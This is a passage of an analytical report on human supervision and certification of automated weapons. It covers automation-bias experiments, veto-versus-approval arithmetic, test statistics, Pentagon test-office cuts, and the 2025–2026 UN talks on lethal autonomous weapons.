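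An aid's mistakes can also do more harm when the aid is more reliable. In a simulated targeting task, Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) gave participants an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. When the aid was wrong, participants with the more reliable version lost more accuracy, presumably because they had learned to check it less.

In more recent experiments on decisions about force, reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024) showed participants a rapid series of images and asked them to identify enemies and decide whether to fire a drone's missile. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, most participants reversed their decision, and their accuracy fell from around 70% to around 50%, no better than chance. The images were deliberately hard to remember, so participants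 had some excuse for deferring, and a Patriot crew looking at an ambiguous track has much the same excuse.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn report a much larger survey experiment, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Respondents identified aircraft, received advice attributed to a person or an AI, and could then change their answer. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little were the most likely to over-rely on it, and the effect levelled off among those who knew more. The experiment predates today's far more capable AI systems, so its measure of trust may be out of date. The pattern is still a reason for caution about short training courses, which could move operators from distrust to too much trust.

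Apart from Mackworth's servicemen, most of these participants were civilians, and none faced death if they hesitated. It is hard to say which way this biases the results. Trained operators know their equipment better than students do, and fear may sharpen their attention, but the crew of the Vincennes misread accurate displays under fire. Errors are also far more frequent in the laboratory than in real operations, because researchers need enough of them to count. An operator who meets one false track in two years may be less ready for it than a student who meets several in an hour.

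Exercises with soldiers are more realistic than laboratory experiments but less realistic than combat. In 2006 the Army tested new Patriot software and a new command post, partly to correct the failures in Iraq. Hawley reported that simulated friendly fire, and the conditions that lead to it, were still "all-too-frequent". He gave no error rate, and he had warned beforehand that the unit was behind in its training. Even so, the result is more troubling than those of the student experiments, because these were real crews working after the Army had studied the earlier mistakes.

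### The supervisor's own mistakes

A supervisor who stops wrong engagements will also stop some that were right. Suppose a system makes 1,000 automatic engagements, of which 5 are wrong. The supervisor catches 60% of the wrong ones, about the rate at which Skitka's students noticed problems the aid had missed, and mistakenly halts 2% of the right ones. In general:

errors prevented = *N* × *w* × *c*

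needed shots blocked = *N* × (1 − *w*) × *h*

*N* is the number of engagements, *w* is the share that are wrong, *c* is the share of wrong engagements the supervisor stops, and *h* is the share of right ones the supervisor stops. With these figures, the supervisor stops 3 wrong engagements and about 20 right ones.

A more suspicious supervisor might catch 80% of the wrong engagements but halt 10% of the right ones. That prevents one more wrong engagement but blocks about 80 more needed shots. Training and better displays can improve both rates, whereas telling the same person to be more careful mostly reduces one kind of mistake while increasing the other.

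The choice between a veto and approval matters when the supervisor doesn't respond in time. Suppose this happens in 10% of cases, whether the engagement is right or wrong, and the supervisor otherwise performs as in the first example. When the supervisor doesn't respond in time, the weapon fires under a veto but not under approval.

| Arrangement | Errors prevented, out of 5 | Needed shots blocked, out of 995 |
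|---|---|---|
| Supervisor always responds | 3 | 20 |
| More suspicious supervisor, always responds | 4 | 100 |
| Veto, no response in 10% of cases | 2.7 | 18 |
| Approval, no response in 10% of cases | 3.2 | 117 |

Switching from a veto to approval prevents half an error more on average, but blocks about 100 more needed shots. During a missile raid, the harm from blocking those shots far outweighs the benefit. The calculation also assumes, in approval's favor, that asking for consent doesn't make people more likely to run out of time.

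The result depends on the share of engagements that are wrong. At the error rate of the Patriot units in Iraq, 182 of the 1,000 engagements would be wrong. The original supervisor, who always responds, would stop 109 of those and block only 16 needed shots. If about 3% of engagements were wrong, the same supervisor would stop as many needed shots as wrong ones.

A supervisor's value also depends on who is in danger. In the earlier example, each missile that got through killed five sailors on average. If every blocked shot lets a missile through, 20 blocked shots would lead to 100 deaths. Preventing three attacks would save 600 people if the targets were airliners carrying 200 each, but only 6 if they were two-seat fighters. A supervisor is therefore much more valuable near an air route than in a closed combat zone. The ship may have time to fire again or use a second weapon, so blocked shots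 will often lead to fewer deaths than in this example.

A single catch rate also doesn't show that supervisors are most likely to miss errors caused by information that both they and the computer rely on. If a friendly aircraft's transponder fails, the computer and the supervisor both see an aircraft that doesn't reply. A supervisor who catches 60% of errors in training, where instructors plant visible clues, may catch far fewer errors of this kind.

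### Veto, approval and better information

The record in Iraq contains good evidence for automatic fire under supervision. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it protected, and the Defense Science Board judged eight of the engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. None of the missiles caused damage or deaths. Hawley criticizes the automatic mode but also warns that a large missile attack could overwhelm operators who supervise too closely.

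The loss of the F/A-18 in Iraq is the accident that best supports requiring approval for each engagement. If the battery had needed a separate command to fire at that track, the order to ready the launchers would not have been enough to kill the pilot. The director might still have approved the shot, because the false track looked like a missile. But a specific request to fire would at least have made clear what the order meant, and would have left a few more seconds for the track to prove false.

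Approval gave much less protection in the other cases. The captains of the Vincennes and the Gettysburg each decided to fire, and the operator in Tehran fired despite a rule that required someone else's permission. The captain of the Vincennes had over three minutes, more than most missile defenders can expect. These cases are evidence against the idea that a human decision on each engagement is a reliable safeguard by itself. They don't show that approval is worse than a veto, because nobody counts the cases in which an officer rejected a recommendation to fire on an airliner.

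After the loss of the F/A-18, the Air Force required its approval for every Patriot shot. Patriot hit no more friendly aircraft in that war, but this also doesn't show whether supervisors can stop a wrong engagement in time, because Patriot launched no more missiles and no more Iraqi ballistic missiles arrived.

Both designs failed because they lacked a reliable second source of information. The Tornado's crew didn't know that their transponder was silent, the Patriot crew had no wider picture of the air traffic, and the operator in Tehran couldn't reach the coordination centre. Someone who could see the flight plan or the view from another ship might have made a great difference, but another approver with the same display probably wouldn't have. This extra information takes time to arrive, so it is most useful for slower tracks.

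Some of the inquiries' remedies would work even when the supervisor fails. The British reviewers wanted every aircraft to test its friend-or-foe reply with a controller soon after take-off, while there was still time to find a fault. The Defense Science Board asked for more operator control over Patriot, but also for safe corridors through which friendly aircraft could return. If a battery can't fire automatically into a corridor, the aircraft in it don't depend on someone noticing a mistake in the last ten seconds. However, an enemy who learns where the corridor is could send a missile through it.

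## How firing limits are tested and certified

Because supervisors often can't catch a weapon's mistake in time, armed forces need evidence before they use it that it will stay within its limits without intervention. They can rarely afford enough live shots to show this directly, so most of the evidence comes from simulation, and the live shots mainly check that the simulations are accurate.

### Clearing an aircraft to release a weapon

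A bomb can hit the aircraft that drops it, because air rushing under the wing may pitch the bomb's nose up or push it sideways. Before anyone uses a new combination of aircraft and bomb, even in training, the U.S. Air Force has to certify that crews can load, carry and release the bomb safely. It also has to verify that the bomb lands where it should.

An office at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida does the engineering for certifying firing limits, under a programme called SEEK EAGLE. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force SEEK EAGLE Office*, it keeps a library of more than 1,500 *stores*, the military's word for the bombs, missiles, pods and tanks that aircraft carry. The standard American guide is the Department of Defense handbook *Aircraft/Stores Compatibility* (1998), which Australia's defence aviation regulator, DASA, also accepts as a design standard. Under the department's procedure,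 engineers first look for a similar store they have already cleared. If none is close enough, they analyse existing data, and they run new tests only where the analysis leaves a gap.

A completely new bomb usually goes through these stages:

1. In a wind tunnel, engineers hold a scale model of the bomb at many positions under a model aircraft and measure the forces on it.
2. A simulation uses those forces to calculate the bomb's path after release at different speeds, heights and accelerations.
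3. Test pilots carry the bomb without dropping it, to check for vibration and dangerous flexing of the wing.
4. The pilots drop it, starting in mild conditions and moving towards the limits. Cameras record each release, and engineers compare it with the simulation before allowing the next.

Certification may involve very few live drops. The U.S. Air Force's *Seek Eagle Pursuit* reports that separation testing of the B61-12 nuclear bomb's tail kit on the F-16 ended with the sixth planned release. *Seek Eagle F-15E Mixed Loads Certification* (1997) describes a larger programme of 35 missions, which covered most of the Air Force's conventional stores. Six drops can't cover every speed and height at which a pilot might release a bomb, but they can show that the simulation was right at six points. Engineers normally choose points where they expect trouble, then trust the simulation in between.

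The limits also protect the crew from their own bomb. If an aircraft flies straight on after a level release, the bomb stays almost directly below it, so the aircraft's distance from the explosion is roughly its height at release. If fragments can fly 900 m upwards (an invented figure), the crew has to release from higher than that, turn away or use a parachute-slowed bomb. The fuze sets another minimum height. A bomb whose fuze takes six seconds to arm falls about 177 m in that time, so it won't explode if it is released from lower than that.

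Automated timing gives the testers more to do. A pilot who times the drop by hand can pick a moment inside the limits, but when a computer times it, the right moment may come anywhere in a manoeuvre. Engineers have to either clear each condition in which the computer might release the bomb or program the computer to withhold release in that condition. The SEEK EAGLE office therefore checks the weapon-delivery part of the aircraft's software as well as the bomb.

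### Checking a launch zone against a missile model

An aircraft's computer has to update the launch zone on the pilot's display continuously, so it uses a simplified calculation. On the ground, engineers can use a far more detailed model with *six degrees of freedom*, meaning the simulated missile can move along three axes and rotate about each of them. The model includes the motor, drag, fins, seeker and guidance.

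Engineers run the detailed model at many launch positions to find where shots start to miss, and compare that boundary with the one the aircraft would display. Suppose six inputs matter, such as the speeds and heights of both aircraft, and the engineers try ten values of each, making a million combinations. If finding the boundary takes ten runs per combination, they need ten million runs. That is far too many to do with live missiles, but 100 processors could finish them in about 28 hours at one second per run.

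One model may not suit every purpose. Steinberg, Kester and colleagues describe how engineers simulated the infrared seeker of the Standard Missile-2 Block IVA, a ship-launched interceptor. Their first version calculated only how strongly the target stood out from the background noise, which let them estimate performance across a wide range of engagements. For questions that needed more detail, they built another version that generated images of the target and passed them to parts of the seeker's real flight software. Using the real software removes one source of error, because engineers don't have to guess how it will react to an image, but the simulated images must still be accurate.

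Engineers use live shots to check the detailed model. They predict the missile's path, fire a missile that carries measuring instruments, and compare its measured path with the prediction. If the missile slows down faster than predicted, they can correct the drag in the model. They then need a different shot to test the corrected model, because it will already fit the shot they used to correct it.

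Errors at the edge of the zone matter more when a computer chooses the firing time. In the earlier example of two aircraft closing at 500 m/s, the missile's true maximum range was 69 km. If the display overestimates this by 5%, the zone begins at about 72.5 km, and a missile fired there falls short. A pilot who waits seven seconds after the shoot cue avoids the error without knowing about it, but a computer set to fire as soon as the target enters the zone will fire too early every time. Designers can easily prevent this by making the computer wait until the target is well inside the zone, but they need to know how large the error is.

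### Simulated raids and live intercepts

Missile-defence testers can't stage a real mass raid, so they use *hardware-in-the-loop* testing, which connects a system's own computers and software to a simulator that supplies artificial sensor data. The computers form tracks, rank threats and order launches much as they would in combat, but no interceptor leaves the ground. Testers can simulate a raid of 50 missiles, then repeat it with a stray airliner added.

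A tracking exercise uses a real target and a simulated intercept. DVIDS's *Long Range Discrimination Radar (LRDR) successfully tracks ballistic missile during test (FTX-26a)* describes one in which an aircraft launched a target representing an intercontinental missile, which flew more than 2,000 km over the Pacific. Radars in Alaska tracked it, and the homeland defence system used their data to simulate an engagement. This tests whether the sensors work together against a real object, but not whether the interceptor would have hit it.

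Live firings are rare. The Pentagon's independent test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), listed 22 missile-defence events in fiscal year 2025. They sort roughly like this:

| Kind of event | Number |
|---|---|
| Live firing of interceptors at targets | 3 |
| Other flights of real missiles or test vehicles, with any intercept simulated | 7 |
| Hardware-in-the-loop tests | 5 |
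| Formal runs of computer simulations | 3 |
| Cyber-attack tests | 3 |
| Radar tracking of objects in space | 1 |

DOT&E observed five of the 22 tests, including one of the three live firings. The office complains that the Missile Defense Agency, which runs most of these tests, often designs flights to demonstrate a new capability rather than to reproduce combat conditions. The tests have included too little variety in decoys, jamming, debris and raid size. In December 2024 DOT&E rejected the agency's test plan because the agency lacked the resources for future flights. The agency has since received money for a replacement test ship and part of the money for another, which removed one of the main reasons for the rejection.

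Delays are an older problem. In 2022 the agency flew six of its nine planned flight tests and met its objectives in five, according to HSToday, citing figures from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress.

Combat provides evidence missing from the tests. During the twelve-day war of June 2025, several American systems faced Iranian missiles, and the agency used the results to improve its software and its tests. Patriot has been used in combat in Ukraine, but DOT&E doesn't have access to the US Army's data for assessing the system's performance. Records of successful intercepts also don't show how often the computer correctly left a friendly aircraft alone, which testers of firing limits need to know too.

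#### Safety boards and new software

Before a weapon reaches its crews, a safety board usually reviews how it could fire by mistake and what the designers have done to prevent that. In the US Navy, this is the Weapon System Explosives Safety Review Board. The Directive on autonomous weapons also requires designers to follow Military Standard 882E, which grades software by how much control it has and how serious a failure could be. When a failure could kill, the standard calls for its most rigorous checks whether or not the software leaves time for a separate safeguard to act. A missile launcher's software therefore needs the same testing even if a supervisor can veto a launch.

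Certification covers a particular version of the software. In June 2025, Patriot's new version destroyed a manoeuvring target that was jamming it, and DOT&E expected operational testing to begin in the following fiscal year. THAAD, the ballistic-missile defence system, has received updates in response to real attacks, and DOT&E wants suitable operational tests of those too. Crews have to work with a known fault while an update is delayed, but rushing the update may introduce a fault that nobody has found yet.

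### Thirty thousand clean trials

A short calculation shows why live tests can't do the job alone. Suppose a system has a probability *p* of firing wrongly in any one trial. The chance of *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians commonly set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is large

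The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the true failure rate were above 3/*n*, a clean record would turn up less than 5% of the time. This gives a 95% upper bound:

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 6 | 39% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

For the two smallest numbers, the table uses the exact formula because 3/*n* is too rough. At three live firings a year, 30,000 trials would take 10,000 years. At a hypothetical price of $50 million each, they would cost $1.5 trillion. A single failure would raise the number needed to about 47,000.

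The table slightly understates the value of live tests because it counts each one only as a pass or a fail. A test flight also produces thousands of measurements of position, speed and temperature, and predicting all of them well is stronger evidence for a model than one extra pass. Testers also choose difficult conditions, which is more informative than repeating an easy shot. But these advantages depend on a model that connects the tested conditions to the untested ones.

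Simulation can easily provide 30,000 trials, or 30 million, but these establish only the failure rate of the simulated weapon. Suppose a simulation shows fewer than one failure in 10,000, but one real engagement in 500 involves something the programmers left out, such as debris from an earlier intercept, and the system fails in half of those. The real failure rate is then at least 1 in 1,000, ten times the simulated bound, and more runs of the same simulation won't reveal the difference.

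Testers *verify* a model by checking that the program calculates what its designers specified, and *validate* it by comparing its results with the real world. *Accreditation* is an official decision that the model is good enough for a particular use. To validate a model, the Missile Defense Agency can reconstruct a past flight in the simulator and compare the results with those of the real flight. It did this in a ground test that Defense Daily described as the first attempt of its kind for the whole system.

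Validation of the agency's models has fallen behind. DOT&E reports that more of them now have independent accreditation, but that the models of debris after an intercept still need validation and Patriot has no accredited model. Enemy missiles also develop faster than the targets and models that represent them. The agency was building a detailed digital simulation of the whole missile-defence system, but removed the funding in fiscal year 2024 and did not restore it the next year. DOT&E thinks nobody can fully assess the system without such a tool. In its assessment a year earlier, DOT&E named the same five main problems, including the need for realistic threats and accredited models, and said they had not changed from the year before that. GAO has separately recommended that models of the next homeland interceptor fully represent the most demanding intercept conditions.

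The problem is gaps in the simulation models rather than a shortage of simulated trials. In missile defence, these gaps are largest for mass raids with jamming and debris, where the argument for automatic fire is also strongest.

### What Section 3 of the Directive requires

Section 3 of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 sets the testing rules for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. They apply whichever purchasing route a programme takes, and whether or not the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) oversees it. A weapon that automates only the timing of fire must meet them too.

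Tests have to be realistic and include enemies who adapt. A target that flies straight and never jams the radar would not be enough. If a ship's gun spares any aircraft that gives a friendly reply, a realistic test would include an aircraft that fakes it. Testers also have to attack the software as hackers would and look for "unanticipated emergent behavior", meaning behavior that nobody designed.

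Engineers must test changes made after the first round of operational testing to ensure that they "have not degraded" critical safety features. Software engineers call this *regression testing*. If a programmer improves the tracking of small drones, for example, testers run the old cases again to check that the gun still holds fire when an airliner crosses the edge of its sector. The Department of Defense wants testers to use automated tools, including simulation, for regression testing whenever feasible.

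The Directive requires each new or revised *operating state*, a combination of settings that a system can be in, to have its own tests, as DOT&E directs. A change to the *state transition matrix*, the table of possible moves between states, may require a new test of the whole system. Even a launcher with only ten on-off settings has 1,024 possible states and more than a million possible moves between them. The Patriot that shot down an American F/A-18 in 2003 fired when an officer's order moved its launchers from standby to ready.

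The last part of Section 3 covers weapons already in use. The service that owns a weapon has to watch for changes in its design or surroundings that call for more tests. For example, a gun tested over open sea needs new tests if the navy moves it to a base beside an airport, even if its software hasn't changed.

Section 3 sets no maximum failure rate. Testing has to give "sufficient confidence" that a system will continue to avoid unintended engagements, and elsewhere the Directive makes a senior Pentagon official responsible for overseeing the development of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. A single maximum for all weapons would make little sense, because a mistake by a missile battery near an air route is far worse than one by a mine-hunting drone. But without a number for each weapon, testers can't calculate how many trials they need, and a programme short of money can run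 fewer trials and still claim sufficient confidence.

The Directive's definition of failure takes account of the drawbacks of caution. Minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still achieving the mission. "Never engaging targets" does not meet this definition, even though it would prevent all unintended engagements.

### Legal reviews and the limits of certification

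Article 36 of Additional Protocol I also requires states to determine whether a new weapon would be illegal in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the Protocol, but the Directive requires legal reviews when the services acquire or modify autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. For weapons that also need senior approval, lawyers complete a preliminary review before formal development and a further review before fielding.

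A legal reviewer checks whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether its users can direct it at a military target and limit its effects. Anyone can see that a user can aim a rifle, but the reviewer needs test results to judge whether users can direct an automatic gun. Those results must show how often the software mistakes an airliner for a missile in the kind of place where the navy will use the gun, because an average over all places could hide a high error rate near airports.

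These reviews cover a weapon's expected use. They don't determine whether a particular attack is lawful, just as approving a rifle doesn't make every shot fired with it lawful. A commander still has to judge distinction, proportionality and precautions for each attack.

Technical certification leaves a similar gap. It can show that a system fires only at objects that meet its criteria, inside the permitted area and time, but not that all those objects are lawful targets. In the earlier warship example, an airliner with a failed transponder met the criteria for firing. If the computer fires at it, the ship kills 200 civilians even though every component worked as certified. Striking the bus in the ICRC's example after the soldiers have got off would be the same kind of mistake.

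Testers can narrow this gap by measuring how often civilians meet the criteria. They could connect a system to live radar for a year with its launchers disconnected, and count how often it tries to fire at an airliner. If it made no attempts in 30,000 flights, the 3/*n* rule would put the rate below about 1 in 10,000. That may still be too high, because beside a route with 300 flights a day, 1 in 10,000 would mean one attempt about every 33 days. The result would also apply only to ordinary traffic, and airliners may fly unusual routes in wartime.

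The gap is smaller for automated timing, because a person has already judged the particular target. Certification then has to show that the computer fires at the track the officer chose, within the permitted time and area. Engineers can test this much more completely than whether a description fits only lawful targets.

### Monitors that block a shot

Designers can also add a *run-time monitor*, a small, separate program that checks the weapon's instructions while it is operating. If the main software commands a shot outside the approved area, after the permission has expired or in untested flight conditions, the monitor blocks it. Some F-16s already use a related system, in which a computer takes over and pulls up when it predicts that the aircraft is about to hit the ground, regardless of why the pilot has not reacted.

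A monitor is much simpler than the software it checks, so engineers can test it more thoroughly. It can also reduce the number of trials needed. Showing directly, with 95% confidence, that a system fires outside its limits less than once in a million trials takes about three million trials without a violation. Suppose the main software gives no bad commands in 3,000 trials, and the monitor catches all 3,000 bad commands given to it deliberately. Each then has a failure rate below one in 1,000, with 95% confidence. If the two fail independently, the combined rate is below one in a million, with at least 90% confidence.

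The weak point is that the monitor may not be independent of the main software. If both programs use the same satellite navigation and an enemy falsifies the signal so that the reported position is off by 5 km, the main software will order a shot in the wrong place and the monitor will allow it. Adding a separate source of position data would help more than improving the monitor.

Designers also have to decide how far the system may depart from expected behaviour before the monitor intervenes. Jurado and McGehee (2022) discuss a similar problem in flight testing, where teams compare an aircraft's behaviour with predictions to decide whether it is safe to continue. They criticise the usual thresholds as subjective and shaped by an organisation's habits, and propose deriving them from ground tests of how much error the flight controls can tolerate. A weapon's designers could similarly set the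 monitor to block shots once measured conditions leave the range in which test results and simulations agree.

Blocking a shot is a safe default for a bomber, which can fly home with its bombs, but it may be fatal for a ship with an incoming missile ten seconds away. A monitor can also enforce only those limits that depend on things it can measure, as with the drone swarm's limits.

### Software that learns from examples

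Machine learning makes certification harder. In conventional software, engineers write the rule for recognising a tank and can check the program against it. A neural network learns from thousands of labelled pictures, and nobody writes down the rule it ends up using. Testers can measure how often the network is right on new pictures, but it may be relying on something irrelevant, such as the desert behind the tanks.

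This also makes it easy to overcount the evidence. Suppose a network correctly classifies 30,000 video frames from 100 flights. Frames from the same flight show nearly the same vehicles, light and background, so in the worst case the 30,000 frames amount to only 100 independent trials. The upper bound on the failure rate is then about 3%, rather than the 1 in 10,000 that 30,000 independent trials would give.

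The Directive requires tests of whether engineers can rapidly reprogram a weapon's autonomy algorithms with new data. This is sensible because an enemy will repaint its tanks, and the weapon must still recognize them. But retraining can also change how a network classifies images unrelated to the new paint, so the old test results no longer fully apply. A service that can retrain a network overnight needs a way to repeat most of its tests almost as fast, which means relying on simulation again.

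The reliability of AI was central to a public dispute in early 2026 between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. The Pentagon wanted permission to use the models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in February that the most advanced AI systems were not yet reliable enough to run weapons that select and engage targets with no human in the loop. He accepted that such weapons might become important for national defence, and offered to work with the Pentagon on reliability. Pentagon officials replied that they did not intend to use the models in that way, and that the law, not a supplier, should set the limits. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

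Amodei's argument is about evidence, so the calculations above apply to it. A general-purpose model accepts almost any text or image, so testers cannot list all its operating states. Its maker replaces it every few months, and each version would need tens of thousands of independent, realistic trials before it became obsolete. The company that builds a model also knows a lot about how it fails.

The argument applied to the models of early 2026. Newer models are considerably more capable, so it needs fresh evidence for each generation. It is weaker against a small network that only distinguishes ships from waves and has a monitor restricting where it can fire. It gives no reason to object to computed bomb release, which needs no learned software.

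### A smaller test office and faster approvals

Several of the safeguards in Section 3 operate "as directed by the DOT&E", the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office the Pentagon has been shrinking. Congress created the office in 1983 after scandals over poorly tested weapons. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered large cuts to it, arguing that it performed "redundant, nonessential, non-statutory functions" and slowed the delivery of weapons, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) also ended the office's contractor support within seven days.

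Members of the U.S. Senate (2026) and the House, in a letter to Hegseth, cite GAO figures showing that the office's authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30. The number of programmes it oversees fell from 265 to 173. The number of programmes per civilian post therefore rose from about two to nearly six, not counting military staff.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Some of the remaining staff had to cover weapons outside their expertise, and the end of a support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months. The staff told GAO that the cuts raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented faults. They have an interest in saying so, but they are also well placed to judge. The armed services still have their own testers, who are closer to the officers who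 want the weapon in service.

The proposed budget would make the reduction harder to reverse. The Pentagon's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026) shows $336.1 million for operational test and evaluation in 2026 and a request for $112.4 million in 2027, a cut of two-thirds. The same request would raise total spending on research, development and testing by about 63%, to $343.7 billion.

A Senate committee's draft defence bill would give DOT&E the added job of ensuring that autonomous weapons work as expected against adaptive enemies, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The bill would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. These records could supply some of the figures that accident inquiries lack, such as how often a crew stopped a wrong engagement, but only if crews report their near misses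 and someone has time to analyse them.

Outsiders now have less information as well. Terrill (2026) reported in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that DOT&E had removed all its public reports from its website, including its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), which had come out only in March. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, has put copies online (POGO, 2026).

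In November 2026 Hegseth also put pressure on officials to approve requests to use counter-drone equipment. His memo tells them to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to a joint task force (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Completed legal reviews now go to the Pentagon's lawyers through the task force's legal adviser.

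The memo addresses a real problem, since drones have been flying over American bases and slow approvals leave them exposed. It keeps legal reviews, and much counter-drone equipment jams drones instead of shooting at them. But an official who asks for another month of tests now has to explain the delay, so the memo would be more balanced if it also required a record of the risks of approving a weapon too early. These risks matter most for equipment that fires automatically near an airport. A few weeks of watching ordinary traffic with the launchers disconnected could reveal that the firing criteria also fit a light aircraft.

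## Whether existing and proposed rules require judgement at each decision

None of the rules now in force plainly requires a person to judge every lethal engagement. Humanitarian law comes closest because it requires someone to judge each attack, but one attack can include several targets and many shots. Governments have been discussing at the UN for more than ten years whether to add a more specific rule. The United States has its own policy, and some senators want to put firmer rules into law.

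### The UN draft of December 2025

The UN talks are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 member states. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts wrote "elements" of a possible instrument, passages that states could later turn into a treaty or something weaker. The group decides by consensus, so one government can block a text that all the others support.

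The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a working draft of 18 December, described "context-appropriate human judgement and control" as necessary for complying with international law. To provide this, it recommended that a person assess the legal obligations, particularly the effects of the weapon's identification, selection and engagement functions, and that states limit the kinds of target, the duration, the area and "the number of engagements that LAWS can undertake autonomously".

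A limit on the number of engagements makes sense only if one approval can cover several, so the draft didn't require a human decision each time. But it left room for a later treaty to set the limit at one for some weapons, which would have had much the same effect as requiring approval for each engagement.

The draft didn't require a veto either. It recommended that people be able to deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that the weapon destroy or disable itself. A drone that nobody could deactivate would have satisfied this if it destroyed itself at the end of its mission.

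### What the final report kept

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, described the report at a meeting the following week, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He said it contains a description of lethal autonomous weapons, prohibitions and restrictions based on humanitarian law, and a requirement for control and human judgement. He said it also contains measures to reduce risks, which rest on a requirement that people can understand how the weapon's use and expected effects vary with circumstances.

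Several earlier provisions didn't survive the last week. Hankyoreh 21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in a South Korean news magazine, compares the final report with a draft from June. Human Rights Watch (2026) lists further cuts. Every provision in this table was already in the December draft:

| Provision | December 2025 draft | September 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Human judgement and control", appropriate to the context | "Control and human judgment" |
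| Limit on the number of autonomous engagements | Recommended | Absent |
| Use of a weapon whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires | Prohibited | Absent |
| Safeguard against a system significantly changing its own mission parameters | Recommended | Absent |
| Duty not to make or transfer weapons that can't comply with the law | Included | Absent |
| Review of major modifications | Recommended | Absent |
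| Regard for ethical considerations | Recommended | Absent |

The most important change here is that the final report no longer recommends that governments limit engagements, though it doesn't forbid them to do so.

Israel and the United States gave different reasons for opposing the draft's ban on weapons with unforeseeable effects. According to Hankyoreh 21, Israel said the law requires a reasonable effort to assess expected harm from the information available, and that battles often bring surprises. This is true, but the draft banned only weapons whose effects people couldn't anticipate and limit "as required by IHL in the circumstances of their use", so it didn't demand perfect foresight. The United States said another provision already covered the point. If so, keeping the ban would have added no new restriction. Austria said no delegation had objected to it before.

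The June draft had also called for weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Russia, India and Israel said that some of these terms were unclear. The next day, a representative of the University of Nottingham offered definitions, describing traceability, for example, as recording and reconstructing a system's inputs, outputs and behaviour. Turkey objected that nobody could expect absolute predictability from a system that learns, and Pakistan replied that nobody was asking for it. All four terms were later dropped. This is a loss for anyone who relies on limits set in advance, because a commander can choose sensible limits only by predicting how the weapon will behave within them.

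According to the United Nations transcript of 3 September, the chair removed the paragraph on making and transferring unlawful weapons because of a dispute over its wording. Some delegations rejected the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, but the chair thought that replacing it with "should" might weaken duties that states already have. He left the matter to future negotiations. Austria, Brazil and Belgium said they regretted the removal but didn't block the report.

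### "Control and human judgment"

The adopted text kept the word "control" but dropped "human" before it, whereas according to the Korean article, the United States and others removed "human control" altogether. The US delegation's summary of the text refers to "control and human judgment", and Human Rights Watch counts the affirmation of human control and judgement among the report's positive elements.

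Supporters of the order "human judgement and control", including Portugal and Pakistan, worried that under the new wording a machine might supply the control by itself. The earlier phrase naturally means that a person does both. Pakistan had explained the difference between judgement and control in 2025. Judgement means answering questions such as whether a target is lawful and whether the expected civilian harm is excessive. Control means being able to act on the answers by starting an attack, stopping it or changing its target.

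Britain defended the new order on the first day of the final session. Its delegate said, according to the United Nations transcript, that only humans exercise judgement, while states put measures of control over their systems so that people respect the law. This describes real weapons fairly well. A run-time monitor that blocks shots outside an approved area controls the weapon without a person making each of its decisions. But the monitor can't tell whether an attack is disproportionate, so a government shouldn't be able to count it as a replacement for somebody who can. The final wording still requires human judgement, but it no longer clearly requires that the person who judges can also stop the weapon.

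Italy's delegate said that people exercise judgement and control "directly or indirectly" under the adopted text. An officer who approves each shot does so directly, while one who sets criteria and switches on an automatic mode presumably does so indirectly. If indirect judgement is enough, the text doesn't require a decision at each engagement.

A few hours before the adoption, according to another United Nations transcript, Turkey's delegate said that the references to control and human judgement should not be read as "requiring constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. In Turkey's view, they also create no legal standard beyond existing law. Turkey can't decide the meaning for other governments, but its reading fits the text, and governments that wanted a stricter rule never got one into the report.

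Bangladesh came close to asking for a rule that requires human judgement at each decision to fire. Its delegate argued that human control should extend beyond defining a category of targets to determining "the specific targets against which force may be applied". That would rule out automated target selection but not automated timing of fire.

### Whether paragraph 25 covers automated timing

Paragraph 25 of the final report describes the weapons that the elements apply to. Its opening, quoted in the legal scholar Aurel Sari's EJIL: Talk! post *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without intervention by a person operating it, in a way that results in loss of life.

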